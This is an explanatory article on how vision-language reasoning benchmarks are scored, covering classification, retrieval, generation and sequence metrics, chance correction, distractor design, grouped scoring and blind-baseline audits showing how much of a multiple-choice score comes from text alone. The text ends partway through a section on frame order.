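# How vision-language reasoning benchmarks are scored: classification, retrieval, generation and sequence metrics, and what each can miss

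## What do these benchmarks test, and what are the four kinds of metric?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in pictures or video together with text and returns an answer, usually in words. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks plus one or more metrics, which are rules for turning a model's answers into a number. Many benchmarks test only whether a model can recognise what is visible, such as the colour of a car or the number of people at a counter. Reasoning benchmarks contain questions whose answers are not visible in the frame, such as what will happen next, what happened a minute ago, why somebody is doing something, or which actions would lead to a goal.

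Research on reasoning about actions is much older than vision-language models. In the late 1950s John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described an "advice taker", a program that could deduce, for instance, that getting from home to the airport requires walking to the car and then driving it there. For about four decades researchers pursued this kind of reasoning mostly in formal logic. Once neural networks became good at handling text and images, researchers in language and vision took up the same questions with photographs and video clips, and they needed ways to score the answers. *Reasoning about Actions over Visual and Linguistic Modalities* (Sampat, Patel and colleagues, 2022) surveys the resulting tasks and metrics and is still a convenient place to start.

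### Four kinds of task

Sampat and colleagues define each kind of task by its input and output. The input is normally a state of the world, an action, or both, and a state may be an image, a video, a structured description or text.

In temporal prediction, the model gets a state and an action, or footage up to a certain moment, and must give what comes next. If a peeled and chopped potato goes into a frying pan, the answer is crisp, golden pieces. In temporal explanation, the model gets the result, sometimes with the initial state, and must name the earlier event or action that explains it. If a carrot has no skin, the answer is that somebody peeled it. In a variant, the model gets the action and the result and must name the initial state, so given freezing and ice, it should answer water.

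Commonsense inference has a looser output: statements that are likely but not visible in the image. From a picture of a man gulping down a glass of water, most people infer that he is thirsty. The best-known dataset, *VisualCOMET* (2020), holds about 1.4 million such statements on about 59,000 film stills, covering events before the still, events after it and the present intent of the people in it. The crowdworkers who wrote the statements saw short clips of what came before and after each still, but they wrote the intents from the still alone. A reference answer is the human-written or recorded answer with which the model's answer is compared. For intents, it rests on one person's reading of a picture, because footage can show whether a man fell into the water but not what he wants.

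In planning tasks, the model is given a goal, usually with a starting state, and must produce a sequence of actions to reach the goal. For example, given cake batter in a pan and a picture of the baked cake, the model should answer that the pan goes into the oven at 350°F for 20 to 25 minutes. Navigation is also a planning task, in which an agent must move through a building to find a place from a description.

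The boundaries between these types are not sharp. Sampat and colleagues also have a separate type, temporal dependency, for questions that relate two actions, such as peeling a banana before eating it. This type overlaps heavily with prediction and explanation, and in their discussion of metrics they place commonsense inference under it.

### Task, answer format and metric

A benchmark builder chooses the task and the answer format separately, though the common phrase "multiple-choice task" combines them. The task is what the model has to work out. The answer format is the form its answer must take: a chosen option, a ranked list, free text, an image or video, or a sequence of actions. The metric then turns that answer into a number.

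In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and coded the task, format and metric of each separately. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the format is a short free answer, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. At least in part, 40.0% of the benchmarks used multiple choice and 81.3% used exact matching, so many must apply exact matching to answers that aren't multiple choice. In *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks*, which covers 211 benchmarks, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly separate metrics specific to an ability from metrics specific to a form of output.

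The distinction affects how *Black Swan* (2024), a benchmark of surprising videos, is scored. Its 1,655 short clips of accidents, pranks and similar events are each split into three parts. In one task, temporal explanation, the model sees the first and last parts and must work out what happened in the middle. The task has three answer formats, in which the model writes its own explanation, picks one of three options, or answers yes or no to a proposed explanation. The metric for the multiple-choice and yes/no formats is accuracy, the share of right answers. Written explanations are scored by their similarity to reference answers, by human ratings, and by a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers.

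With three options, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest at 65.1%, and an open model called VideoChat2 came last at 29.9%, slightly below the one in three expected from guessing. On the yes/no questions, VideoChat2 rose to second place with 63.0%, ahead of GPT-4o at 62.4%. These 2024 models' scores are out of date, but the reversal is still instructive because the videos and the task stayed the same and the main change was the answer format.

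### The four families

Sampat and colleagues sort the metrics into four families and give a reason for matching each to certain tasks.

Classification metrics, such as accuracy and F1, suit tasks with fixed categories or a short list of plausible options, because a program can mark each answer right or wrong without judging its wording. Many temporal prediction and temporal explanation tasks use them, mostly multiple-choice ones.

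Retrieval metrics, such as recall@k and median rank, suit tasks in which the model must rank a fixed set of answers, called the candidate pool, by how well each one fits. They are common in temporal prediction, where the set of possible answers may be finite and several may be correct, with the number varying by question. A benchmark builder could label every correct answer and treat the task as multi-label classification, but ranking avoids that work.

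Generation metrics score free-form output, which can't be checked against a fixed list of answers. BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr compare a written answer with reference answers. For images, the usual choice is FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares generated pictures with real ones. Sampat and colleagues place most commonsense inference tasks in this category, along with prediction tasks in which the model must produce the next frame of a video.

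The last family, sequence metrics, is used for planning and navigation tasks. The answer is an ordered series of actions, which should turn the starting state into the goal. Typical measures are the success rate, the length of the agent's path and the share of sub-goals it reaches.

Temporal prediction thus appears in three of the four families. The scheme matches tasks to metrics mostly by the form of the answer rather than the kind of reasoning, so it is a better guide to which metrics suit an answer format than to which suit a task. Only planning has a family to itself, and later benchmarks also test planning in other ways. In *EgoPlan-Bench2*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) test it by multiple choice. The model gets a video of the progress so far, an image of the present moment and a goal in words, and it picks the next action from four. They argue that people revise their plans as they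 go, so producing a complete plan at once imitates them poorly. They also argue that errors accumulate over long sequences, so it makes sense to master the next step first. Both points are fair, but a model that picks well from a list may still be unable to come up with the options itself. In *WorldGuide* (2026), the plan is a generated video, and Google's Gemini model credits a sub-goal only if its effect is visible on screen.

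The 2022 survey also has a table of the best score on each dataset, but it is out of date and doesn't show how well current systems perform. On ALFRED, a benchmark of household chores in simulated homes, it lists models at 34.0% in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 91% for people. The scores also can't be compared across datasets because they use different metrics, such as accuracy (56.1% on one dataset), BLEU (0.09 on another) and recall (99.8% on a third).

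The pairings of task and metric have lasted better. Steunou, Tevissen and El Yacoubi (2026), in *Why Is Video Still So Expensive?*, still list accuracy for questions about video, BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr for captions, and recall@k with median rank for retrieval. However, benchmarks now rely more on classification metrics. The same survey describes current benchmarks for video models as mostly multiple choice or structured question answering. In another survey, *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026), most of the more than forty video benchmarks in one table use multiple choice, alone or with another format.

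### One clip, five answer formats

Suppose a clip shows a woman filling a kettle, switching it on and dropping a teabag into a mug. The clip stops when the kettle has boiled. In the full recording, she then pours the water into the mug. A benchmark builder who wants to test temporal prediction can ask a model "what happens next?" and let it answer in at least five ways.

| Answer format | A possible answer | What the metric counts | Family |
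|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among options | Option B of four: "she pours the water into the mug" | Whether the chosen option is the right one | Classification |
| Ranking | A pool of 1,000 descriptions, sorted from likeliest to least likely | How near the top the recorded continuation stands | Retrieval |
| Written sentence | "She pours hot water over the teabag." | How much of its wording the sentence shares with the reference answers | Generation |
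| Generated frame | A picture of her tilting the kettle over the mug | How closely the model's pictures, as a set, resemble real ones | Generation |
| List of steps | Pour the water, wait, take out the teabag, add milk | How many steps match the recorded ones, in the recorded order | Sequence |

Researchers have used every version in the table. Furnari and Farinella (2020), in *Rolling-Unrolling LSTMs for Action Anticipation from First-Person Video*, used the ranking version on video from cameras that people wore while cooking. They point out that the future is uncertain, since somebody who has just washed a container may put it down, close the tap or reach for a spoon. Similarly, the woman with the kettle might fetch the milk first. The model therefore offers several guesses and earns credit if the recorded action is among the first few.

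*Video-as-Answer* (Cheng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) combines the written and the visual versions. Its system states the next event in a sentence and then generates a video of it. The sentence is scored with BLEU and ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, and the video is scored with a variant of FID made for video and with similarity scores. *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026) scores lists of steps by the share of lists that match the recorded one exactly, the share of positions that hold the right step, and the overlap between the predicted and recorded lists. A four-step tea plan with two steps swapped scores zero on the first metric and 50% on the second.

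The last row of the table also changes the task slightly. Listing steps in answer to "what happens next?" is still prediction, but over a longer period. If the question names a goal, as in "how does she get from here to a cup of tea?", the task becomes planning.

A benchmark's builder has some choice of metric even when the task is fixed. *VisualCOMET* used BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr to score the sentences that models wrote, and it also had the same models rank a pool of 50 candidates to pick out the human-written inferences. The strongest model scored 13.5 on BLEU-2, a version of BLEU that looks at single words and word pairs, and 38.7% on the ranking. The table by Sampat and colleagues includes only the ranking score.

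### Inflated scores and hidden failures

Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence on whether a benchmark's score reflects the reasoning it was built to test. Two things can go wrong, and both could happen with the tea clip.

A score is inflated when it is higher than the reasoning being tested would earn. Suppose a question about a video has four options: the woman pours the water into the mug, fetches the milk, throws the kettle out of the window, or puts the kettle to bed. The last two are distractors (wrong options) so silly that a model can rule them out without the video and guess between the other two. Over a hundred such questions, it should get about fifty right, while guessing among all four options would get twenty-five, the chance level. An accuracy of 50% therefore looks like partial understanding of the video, even though the model never received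 it. Real benchmarks have the same weakness. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) ran blind baselines, in which the model gets the question and options but no video, and found accuracy well above chance across six benchmarks.

A hidden failure is a reasoning error that leaves the score unchanged or barely changes it. Here the model watches the clip but mistakes the kettle for a jug of cold water and concludes that the woman is about to have a drink. It still chooses "she pours the water into the mug" and gets the point, as would a model that had noticed the steam and the teabag. The mistake would matter a good deal if a household robot had to decide whether to hand the mug to a child. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to benchmarks that rarely check intermediate steps, so a correct final answer may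 rest on wrong deductions or a superficial correlation.

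## What do accuracy and F1 measure, and when are they the right choice?

Accuracy, the share of right answers, treats every mistake alike. F1 takes account of which answers the model gives, and it does so one class at a time, a class being one of the possible answers. For the class "yes", precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

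F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When there are several classes, their F1 scores can be combined in two ways. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 adds up the counts from all classes and computes one F1 score from the totals. If each question has one correct answer and the model gives exactly one, every mistake is a false alarm for one class and a miss for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. Micro-F1 is therefore useful as a separate metric only when a question can have several correct answers.

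Suppose the right answer to 50 of a benchmark's 100 yes/no questions is "yes". A model that always says "yes" has an accuracy of 50%. Its precision on "yes" is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Its F1 on "no" is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.33. A model that tosses a coin also has an accuracy of about 50%, but its F1 on each class and its macro-F1 are all about 0.5. Reporting only the F1 on "yes" would therefore rank the model that always says "yes" above the coin.

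Accuracy and macro-F1 differ more when one class is rare. *MMTA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines images or video with sensor readings and text, includes a task in which the model predicts whether a hospital patient will die during the stay. Patients died in 20 of the 150 cases. A model that always predicts survival would have 87% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.46, because it would identify none of the patients who died.

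F1 needs classes that keep the same meaning from one question to the next, such as "yes", "no" or "the patient dies". Option B in one ordinary multiple-choice question is unrelated to option B in the next, so an F1 score for the letter B would mean very little. Accuracy is the sensible metric for these questions.

### Correcting for chance

Guessing earns 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options, so raw accuracies from different answer formats aren't comparable. The usual correction is:

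corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions correctly and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance. Solving for *k* gives the formula. A model that only guesses gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1.

On *Black Swan*, GPT-4o scores 65.1% on questions with three options and 62.4% on yes/no questions, but after correction for chance the scores are 0.48 and 0.25.

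This correction is weak because it assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among all the options. In the kettle example, the model that got 50% without the video by ruling out the two silly options would still have a corrected score of 0.33. It is therefore better to replace chance with the accuracy of a blind baseline, if somebody has measured it. When some classes are much more common than others, chance can be replaced with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the hospital task, this would turn an accuracy of 90% into a corrected score of 0.25.

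### When a short list of answers is enough

Classification metrics need a short list of possible answers and agreement on which one is right. Grading then takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time. *VCR*, a benchmark of 290,000 questions about film stills, gives four options per question for this reason. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), the paper that introduced it, reports that the metrics then available for generated sentences often scored wrong machine-written text higher than correct human-written text.

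Labels are most reliable where the benchmark's builders control the events. *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) contains 20,000 synthetic videos of colliding objects, and the cause of each collision is known because a physics engine produced it. One task in *MMTA* asks which parts are missing from a model rocket on an assembly line, and the factory's staff had removed those parts by hand. The labels are less reliable in an *MMTA* driving task, where a set of rules assigns the reason a car braked. Two annotators checked 100 of these labels and found 96 correct, so a flawless model would lose about four points.

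Accuracy and F1 are less suited to questions about intent or likely consequences, because several answers may be reasonable. A benchmark builder can still write four options and mark one as correct, but the difficulty then depends heavily on the other three.

### Where the wrong options come from

Writing good distractors by hand is expensive, and handwritten ones may be shorter or vaguer than the right answers, a pattern a model can learn without understanding the question. *VCR* avoids this with adversarial matching, which reuses each correct answer exactly three times as a distractor for other questions. Each answer is therefore right one time in four, so its wording alone gives no hint.

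The procedure must find distractors that fit the question without being correct. For each question and each candidate answer, one language model estimates how relevant the candidate is to the question, and another estimates how likely it is to mean the same as the right answer. The two estimates combine into a weight:

weight = log(relevance) + λ × log(1 − similarity)

For the question "Why is the woman filling the kettle?", the right answer is "She wants a cup of tea". With invented estimates and λ set to 1, three candidates would score as follows.

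| Candidate distractor | Relevance | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She is about to make a hot drink" | 0.80 | 0.90 | −2.53 |
| "She is going to water the plants" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| "He has missed his train" | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.01 |

The plants are chosen as the distractor. If λ were 0, similarity would not count, and the hot drink would be chosen even though it is a correct answer. Raising λ makes it less likely that a distractor is also correct, but it makes the questions easier. The builders tried several values on crowdworkers and chose one at which people still got more than 90% right. An algorithm then matches all questions and answers together in three rounds, using each answer as a distractor once per round.

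The method was tested by giving BERT, a language model, only the four options. It got 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the question added, but still no picture, it got 53.9%, so matching removed the shortcut of using the options alone but not that of using the question and options without the picture.

The effect of distractors is easiest to see when the questions stay the same and only the distractors change. In *Visual Goal-Step Inference using wikiHow*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2021) gave models a written goal, such as "bake fish", and four pictures, one of which showed a step towards it. They chose the three wrong pictures in three ways: at random from other articles, by visual similarity to the right picture, or from articles in the same wikiHow category.

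| Accuracy (chance 25%) | Random | Similar pictures | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeViSE | 67.2% | 33.6% | 45.6% |
| Similarity network | 69.0% | 62.3% | 49.8% |
| LXMERT | 71.8% | 42.6% | 28.9% |
| Triplet network with BERT | 72.8% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
| People | 84.5% | 82.1% | 75.5% |

With random distractors, all four models score within six points of one another. When the distractors are no longer random, LXMERT, a model trained to link words with objects in pictures, falls from 71.8% to 28.9%, barely above chance, and from second place to last. Yang and colleagues suspect that it relied on recognising objects, which doesn't help when every option shows kitchen equipment. This reliance also inflated its score with random distractors, because matching "fish" with a picture of a fish is enough when the other pictures show a tyre and a dog.

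Human scores also fell by nine points. The human figures come from only 100 questions per condition, so some of that drop may be noise. Some of the harder distractors may also have been correct. For example, a picture of someone preheating an oven shows a step towards baking fish, even if it comes from an article about bread. *VCR* uses λ to manage that risk, but picking distractors at random within a category has no such safeguard.

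Accuracy can also mislead when distractors are small edits of the right answer, because a model can find the answer by comparing the options. Suppose the correct caption is "she cuts three slices with her right hand", and the distractors are "she cuts two slices with her right hand", "she cuts three slices with her left hand" and "she breaks three slices with her right hand". Each distractor differs from the correct caption in one place but from the other distractors in two, so the correct caption is the one most similar to the rest.

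Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *TemporalBench*, asked GPT-4o to pick the correct caption for a video without showing it the video. It was right 83.3% of the time. They then built two of the distractors from a wrong caption, so that the wrong caption was the one most similar to the other options, and GPT-4o picked it 66.4% of the time.

### Credit only for a whole group

Their remedy, multiple binary accuracy, splits a question with several distractors into pairs, each with the correct caption and one distractor. The model gets credit only if it chooses correctly in every pair. A pair has no middle option. With three distractors, the method also lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 12.5%.

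On short clips, GPT-4o was right on 75.7% of the individual pairs but got every pair right for only 38.5% of the captions. People scored 89.7% and 67.9% on the short clips. On longer videos, GPT-4o scored 70.5% and 32.7%. These 2024 results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the size of the drop still matters because readers may be too quick to take it as proof that the model's understanding was patchy.

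Much of the gap between per-pair and whole-caption accuracy is arithmetic. A model that gets each of five independent questions right 90% of the time gets all five right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. At 80% per question the figure is 33%, and at 70% it is 17%. *TemporalBench* has about 4.5 pairs per caption on average. If GPT-4o's mistakes had fallen at random, its 75.7% accuracy per pair would have given between 28% and 39% for whole captions, depending on how unevenly the pairs are spread across captions. The reported 38.5% is within that range.

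*CLEVRER* gives better evidence for grouping. Its questions about causes and hypothetical changes have up to four options, any number of which may be right, and the model must judge each one. Yi and colleagues report accuracy per option and per question, counting a question as correct only if the model judges every option correctly. These are some of the 2019 results for counterfactual questions, such as what would happen without the grey object.

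| Method | Per option | Per question |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.1% | 10.3% |
| Always the commonest answer | 50.2% | 1.0% |
| TVQA+, a video question-answering model | 53.9% | 4.1% |
| MAC (V+), a visual reasoning model | 63.5% | 25.1% |

On *CLEVRER*, TVQA+ scores slightly better than guessing per option but less than half as well as guessing per question, probably because it tends to give the same answer for every option of a question. The benchmark balances right and wrong options, so a model that does this gets about half the options right but almost never gets a whole question right. The per-option score hides this tendency, which is the same as always answering "yes".

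*Video-MME-v2* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version, with 800 videos, four linked questions per video and eight options per question. In groups that test one skill from several angles, a model with *N* right answers gets (*N*/4)², so one right answer earns 6% of full credit, two earn 25% and three earn 56%. In groups that follow a chain of reasoning, only the right answers before the first mistake count. For example, when a character fakes his death, the questions cover the visible signs of death, the details that don't fit, the purpose of the trick and the conclusion, in that order. A model that gets the first two and the last one right gets credit for two. *VCR* uses a simpler rule of this kind, giving joint credit only when the model picks both the right answer and the right rationale.

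The squared score can separate models that have the same accuracy. For example, two models could each answer 75% of the questions correctly in 100 groups of the first kind. If one gets all four right in 75 groups and none in the other 25, it scores 75. If the other gets three right in every group, it makes a mistake on every video and scores 56.

It is less clear whether real models differ in this way. When the benchmark came out in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best among the models tested, with an accuracy of 66.1% and a group score of 49.4, against 94.9% and 90.7 for people. Fu and colleagues take the drop from accuracy to group score as a sign that even the best models don't answer related questions consistently. But if a model's accuracy is *p* and its four answers are independent, the squared rule gives an expected score of *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/4. That is 49.3 for Gemini 3 Pro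 and 37.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had an accuracy of 55.6% and a reported score of 37.0.

The comparison is rough, because the reported scores also include the reasoning chains, which follow a different rule and have questions that get progressively harder. Still, it casts doubt on the ratio of group score to accuracy, which the benchmark uses as an indicator of robustness. That ratio is 74.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40.4% for a much weaker model, LLaVA-Video-7B. Independent answers at the same accuracies would produce about 75% and 43%, so the ratio mostly reflects accuracy. The rankings hardly change either. Gemini 3 Flash and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro trade places, for example, but their accuracies are only 0.6 points apart.

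Grouped scoring reduces the score a model can get by guessing. On *Video-MME-v2*, guessing alone would give an accuracy of 12.5% and a squared score of about 4. Grouped scoring also exposes a model that gives the same verdict on everything. Otherwise it mainly lowers scores, and a low group score is evidence of inconsistency only if it is below what independent mistakes would produce at the same accuracy.

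Grouping also increases the effect of errors in the answer key. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a flawless model loses two points of ordinary accuracy. If questions are scored in groups of five and a group earns credit only when all five answers are right, the same model loses nearly ten points.

### Answers that a program can't read

A model may fail to give an answer that can be graded, for example by writing a paragraph where the benchmark expects a letter or running out of memory halfway through a long video. Leaving these cases out inflates the model's score, especially if it fails mostly on the longest and hardest inputs. Zhang and colleagues account for these failures with a success-weighted macro-F1, which multiplies macro-F1 by the share of questions that yielded a readable answer. A model with a macro-F1 of 0.90 and readable answers to 80% of the questions gets 0.72.

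A model that gives a readable answer to every question and has a macro-F1 of 0.72 gets the same score. One model may need a stricter output format and the other better reasoning, but you can't tell which from the combined score. *MMTA* therefore also lists the rate of readable answers and the macro-F1 separately. In a task on why a robot failed, the small open model InternVL3.5-4B gave a readable answer only 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash always gave one, so its low macro-F1 of 0.126 was due entirely to wrong answers.

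How unreadable answers are counted can change an F1 score. On a task about whether a person wearing a headset carried out a job correctly, InternVL3.5-4B had a macro-F1 of 0.514 on the 49.3% of its answers that were readable. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the main results table lists 0.340. Counting each unreadable answer once, as a missed case, gives roughly 0.340 if the score is not also multiplied by the readable share.

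A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, ran out of memory on every question in both the robot task and the headset task. The table gives it a zero for the headset task but a dash for the robot task, and its average of 0.275 leaves the robot task out. If both were scored as zero, its average would be 0.229, and it would drop below Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, at 0.268, to last place.

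## How much of a multiple-choice score can be earned without watching the video?

A model answering a multiple-choice question about a video receives the video, the question and the options. Accuracy measures how often the model picks the right option, but not which of these inputs it relied on. To find out, researchers remove one input and run the test again.

Piercy and colleagues at OnDeck AI tested this in November 2026 on six benchmarks. NExT-QA has questions about what people in everyday clips are doing and why, EgoSchema uses three-minute first-person videos, and LVBench uses very long ones. QBench-Video covers picture quality, while Perception Test and Video-MME-v2 are more general. They tested four systems. One was Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model that takes in the video and answers in a single call. The other three were agents, which work through a video over many steps by calling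 tools, for example to search for a clip or inspect a frame.

### The same questions without the video

The main test was a blind baseline, in which the model answered without the video. Five other baselines were rules that need no model, such as choosing the longest option or the option that shares the most words with the question. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 3.6 Flash and of the best rule for each benchmark. The last column is the share of the model's score above chance that remained without the video.

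| Benchmark | Chance | Best simple rule | No video | Full input | Share left without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 46% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12% |

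Replacing the video with a black screen gave nearly the same results as leaving it out. When the researchers kept the video but hid the question and options, and told the model to reply with a letter, accuracy fell to about chance. So favouring certain letters did not help the model, and its above-chance accuracy without the video came from the wording of the questions and options.

Some questions can be answered without the video. One EgoSchema question asks for the two materials used to stir paint in a coconut shell, and only one of the five options names two. An LVBench question asks what colour of coat Melania Trump wore to a meeting in Helsinki, which a model may have learned from news reports. The test questions may also have been in the models' training data. Piercy and colleagues don't claim that this happened, because they can't inspect that data.

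The blind score on QBench-Video depends heavily on how the scoring program reads the answers. The benchmark's own program accepts only a bare letter, but the model put its letter in parentheses in 562 of 868 cases. That program scored the blind run at 17.3%, while a more tolerant one scored the same answers at 50.8%. Anyone who trusted the lower score, which is twenty points below chance, would have concluded that the text alone did not help the model answer.

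### Why the wording is often enough

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, sorted the questions that models can answer from text alone into four groups:

- The wording contains a hint. Asked how a cookie changes after being decorated, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful".
- General knowledge supplies the answer, such as the rope that supports a person climbing down a cliff.
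- The other options are implausible. Cooking oil goes into the wok, not into the sink or onto the floor.
- The model imagines a typical scene that happens to match the video, such as a cat grooming itself.

Stronger models score higher without the video. On the original Video-MME, which has four options per question, GPT-4o got 47.0% without the video and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 58.2%. Video-MME had tried to remove questions that the leading model of the time could answer without the video, but this kind of test can go out of date as models improve.

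The paper's main finding is that 40–60% of the questions in popular benchmarks can be answered from text alone. This is too high because it includes lucky guesses. On Video-MME, GPT-5 scores 48.2% from text alone, which falls to 31% after correction for chance. The corrected figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 44%.

A benchmark can avoid this problem, at least for weaker models. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which tests memory over long first-person recordings, a text model with 8 billion parameters scored 23.8% without the video, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A larger model might do better. An ordinary blind test can also miss patterns that appear only across many of a benchmark's questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore proposes training a small model on the text of most of the questions, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different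 splits until every question has been tested. If the model beats chance, the text contains a pattern that other models could learn.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, tested how well 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks can be answered without the video, using up to 300 questions from each. They compared the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 32 frames with the best accuracy of several methods that used no frames. These methods used the options alone, the question and options, or the answers to other questions in the benchmark. On 35 benchmarks, the best accuracy without frames was within five points of Gemini's accuracy with frames, or above it. Such benchmarks made up 19% of those released up to 2024 and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect the share rose because benchmark builders now use language models to write questions and answers.

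The count of 35 has two limitations. A benchmark can fail this test because it is so hard that even the model with the video scores near chance, which was common where the options alone were enough. Some benchmarks may also have failed because the blind reader was the stronger model, since Claude Opus 5 was one of the blind readers but the model with the video was always Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### What happens when the options disappear

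Piercy and colleagues also kept the video and hid the options, so the model had to write its own answer. Two model judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, compared each answer with the text of the correct option and rated it from 0 to 100, with 80 or above counted as correct. On EgoSchema, Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 22.6% with the Anthropic judge and 30.2% with the OpenAI judge. On NExT-QA, it fell from 86.7% to 63.2% and 54.0%, respectively.

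Guessing accounts for only part of the fall on EgoSchema. In another test, a language model that could not see the video matched each written answer to the closest option, and the score for the same answers rose from 22.6% to 73.9%. Under the judge's standard, an answer should cover most of the correct option, which on EgoSchema is often a long description. Matching only requires the answer to be closer to the right option than to the four wrong ones, so a vague or partly wrong answer can pass. The share of questions the model could answer probably lies between the two scores.

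The size of the gap also depends on the rating a written answer needs to count as correct. Averaged over all the benchmarks, systems and judges, multiple-choice scores are 13 points higher than written-answer scores with a cut-off of 50, 29 points higher with 80 and 42 points higher with 90.

*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with simpler answers, in which models described a character's outfits in order of appearance in a long video and got half marks for partly correct answers. Qwen, an open model, scored 37.2% with answer options and 19.2% without, and InternVL2 fell from 38.0% to 13.0%. None of the 151 written answers from three open models was fully correct, so their scores without options came entirely from half marks. There were only about 50 questions per model, but a strict judge is unlikely to explain the result, because a human rater who checked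 20 of the answers agreed with the judge about which ones were fully correct.

### Do the options guide the search for evidence?

Answer options could guide an agent's search for evidence, since an option that mentions milk might lead it to look for a fridge. A multiple-choice score would then overstate how well the agent finds evidence on its own. Or the options could help only at the end, when the agent turns what it has found into an answer.

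Piercy and colleagues built Option-Delayed Replay to separate these effects. The agent first works on the question without options, while the program records every tool call and its result. The program then restores the agent to a chosen point in that record, adds the options and lets it continue. An agent that gets the options halfway through can still use them to search, but one that gets them at the last step can only choose among them.

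These are the results for Gaia, OnDeck's own agent, on two of the benchmarks.

| Gaia's accuracy | EgoSchema | LVBench |
|---|---|---|
| Options from the start | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Options from halfway | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Options at the last step | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| No options, Anthropic judge | 18.2% | 58.7% |
| No options, OpenAI judge | 24.2% | 53.3% |

Across all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, showing the options only at the last step gave a score within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice. Both scores come from chosen options, so the comparison doesn't depend on a judge. The small difference is good evidence that options don't help mainly by guiding the search, and that the agents had gathered nearly everything they needed to choose before they saw the options.

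Showing the options halfway through somewhat changed what the agents did next. The share of next actions that searched for clips rose from 4.0% to 10.1%, and the share that inspected frames fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. But the agents didn't stop earlier or look at different parts of the video.

Replay hides the options during the search, but the agent sees them alongside its notes when it chooses an answer. It can then reinterpret what it found in light of the options. It can also rule out implausible options, and Gaia got 44.4% on EgoSchema without any video. A high replay score therefore doesn't prove that the agent found the evidence.

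Text-only models can gain more from the answer options alone. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), models saw the options but not the question. Every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model, and the best scored 13 points above guessing.

### Options that match the picture

A blind baseline can't detect shortcuts that rely on the video but not the question. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) tested for these shortcuts by giving five open models the picture or video and the answer options, but not the question. Average accuracy across six benchmarks (three image and three video) was 51.6%, compared with 61.1% when the models also got the question.

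They call this Easy-Options Bias and trace it to wrong options that don't fit the picture. If a clip shows a woman with a kettle and the options are pouring water, feeding a horse, driving a car and playing the piano, a model can find the answer without the question. CLIP, which only measures how well a text matches an image, scored 42.1% by choosing the option that best matched the picture.

The remedy was to write new distractors. One model describes the video, and a second uses the description, the question and the right answer to write 128 wrong answers. A program then sorts these into four groups by meaning and picks the one in each group that best matches the video. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NExT-QA, where chance is 20%.

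| Distractors | Video, question and options | Video and options only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% | 62.3% |
| New | 50.4% | 25.6% |

Without the question, the model does little better than chance with the new distractors. The fall from 79.6% to 50.4% is harder to interpret because some of the new distractors may be correct answers, as with the harder wikiHow pictures.

In the OnDeck audit, the difference between the scores with and without the video measures what the video adds. Some of that gain may come from this same shortcut of matching options to the picture without using the question.

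### Does the order of the frames matter?

Temporal prediction and temporal explanation both depend on the order of events, so a benchmark for them should be harder when the frames are out of order. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, tests this with an information ladder. The model answers each question with blank frames, then with a single frame, and then with the full video. A separate run shows it all the frames in random order. The full-video score minus the single-frame score measures how much the model gains from having several frames, and the full-video score minus the shuffled score measures how much it gains from their order.

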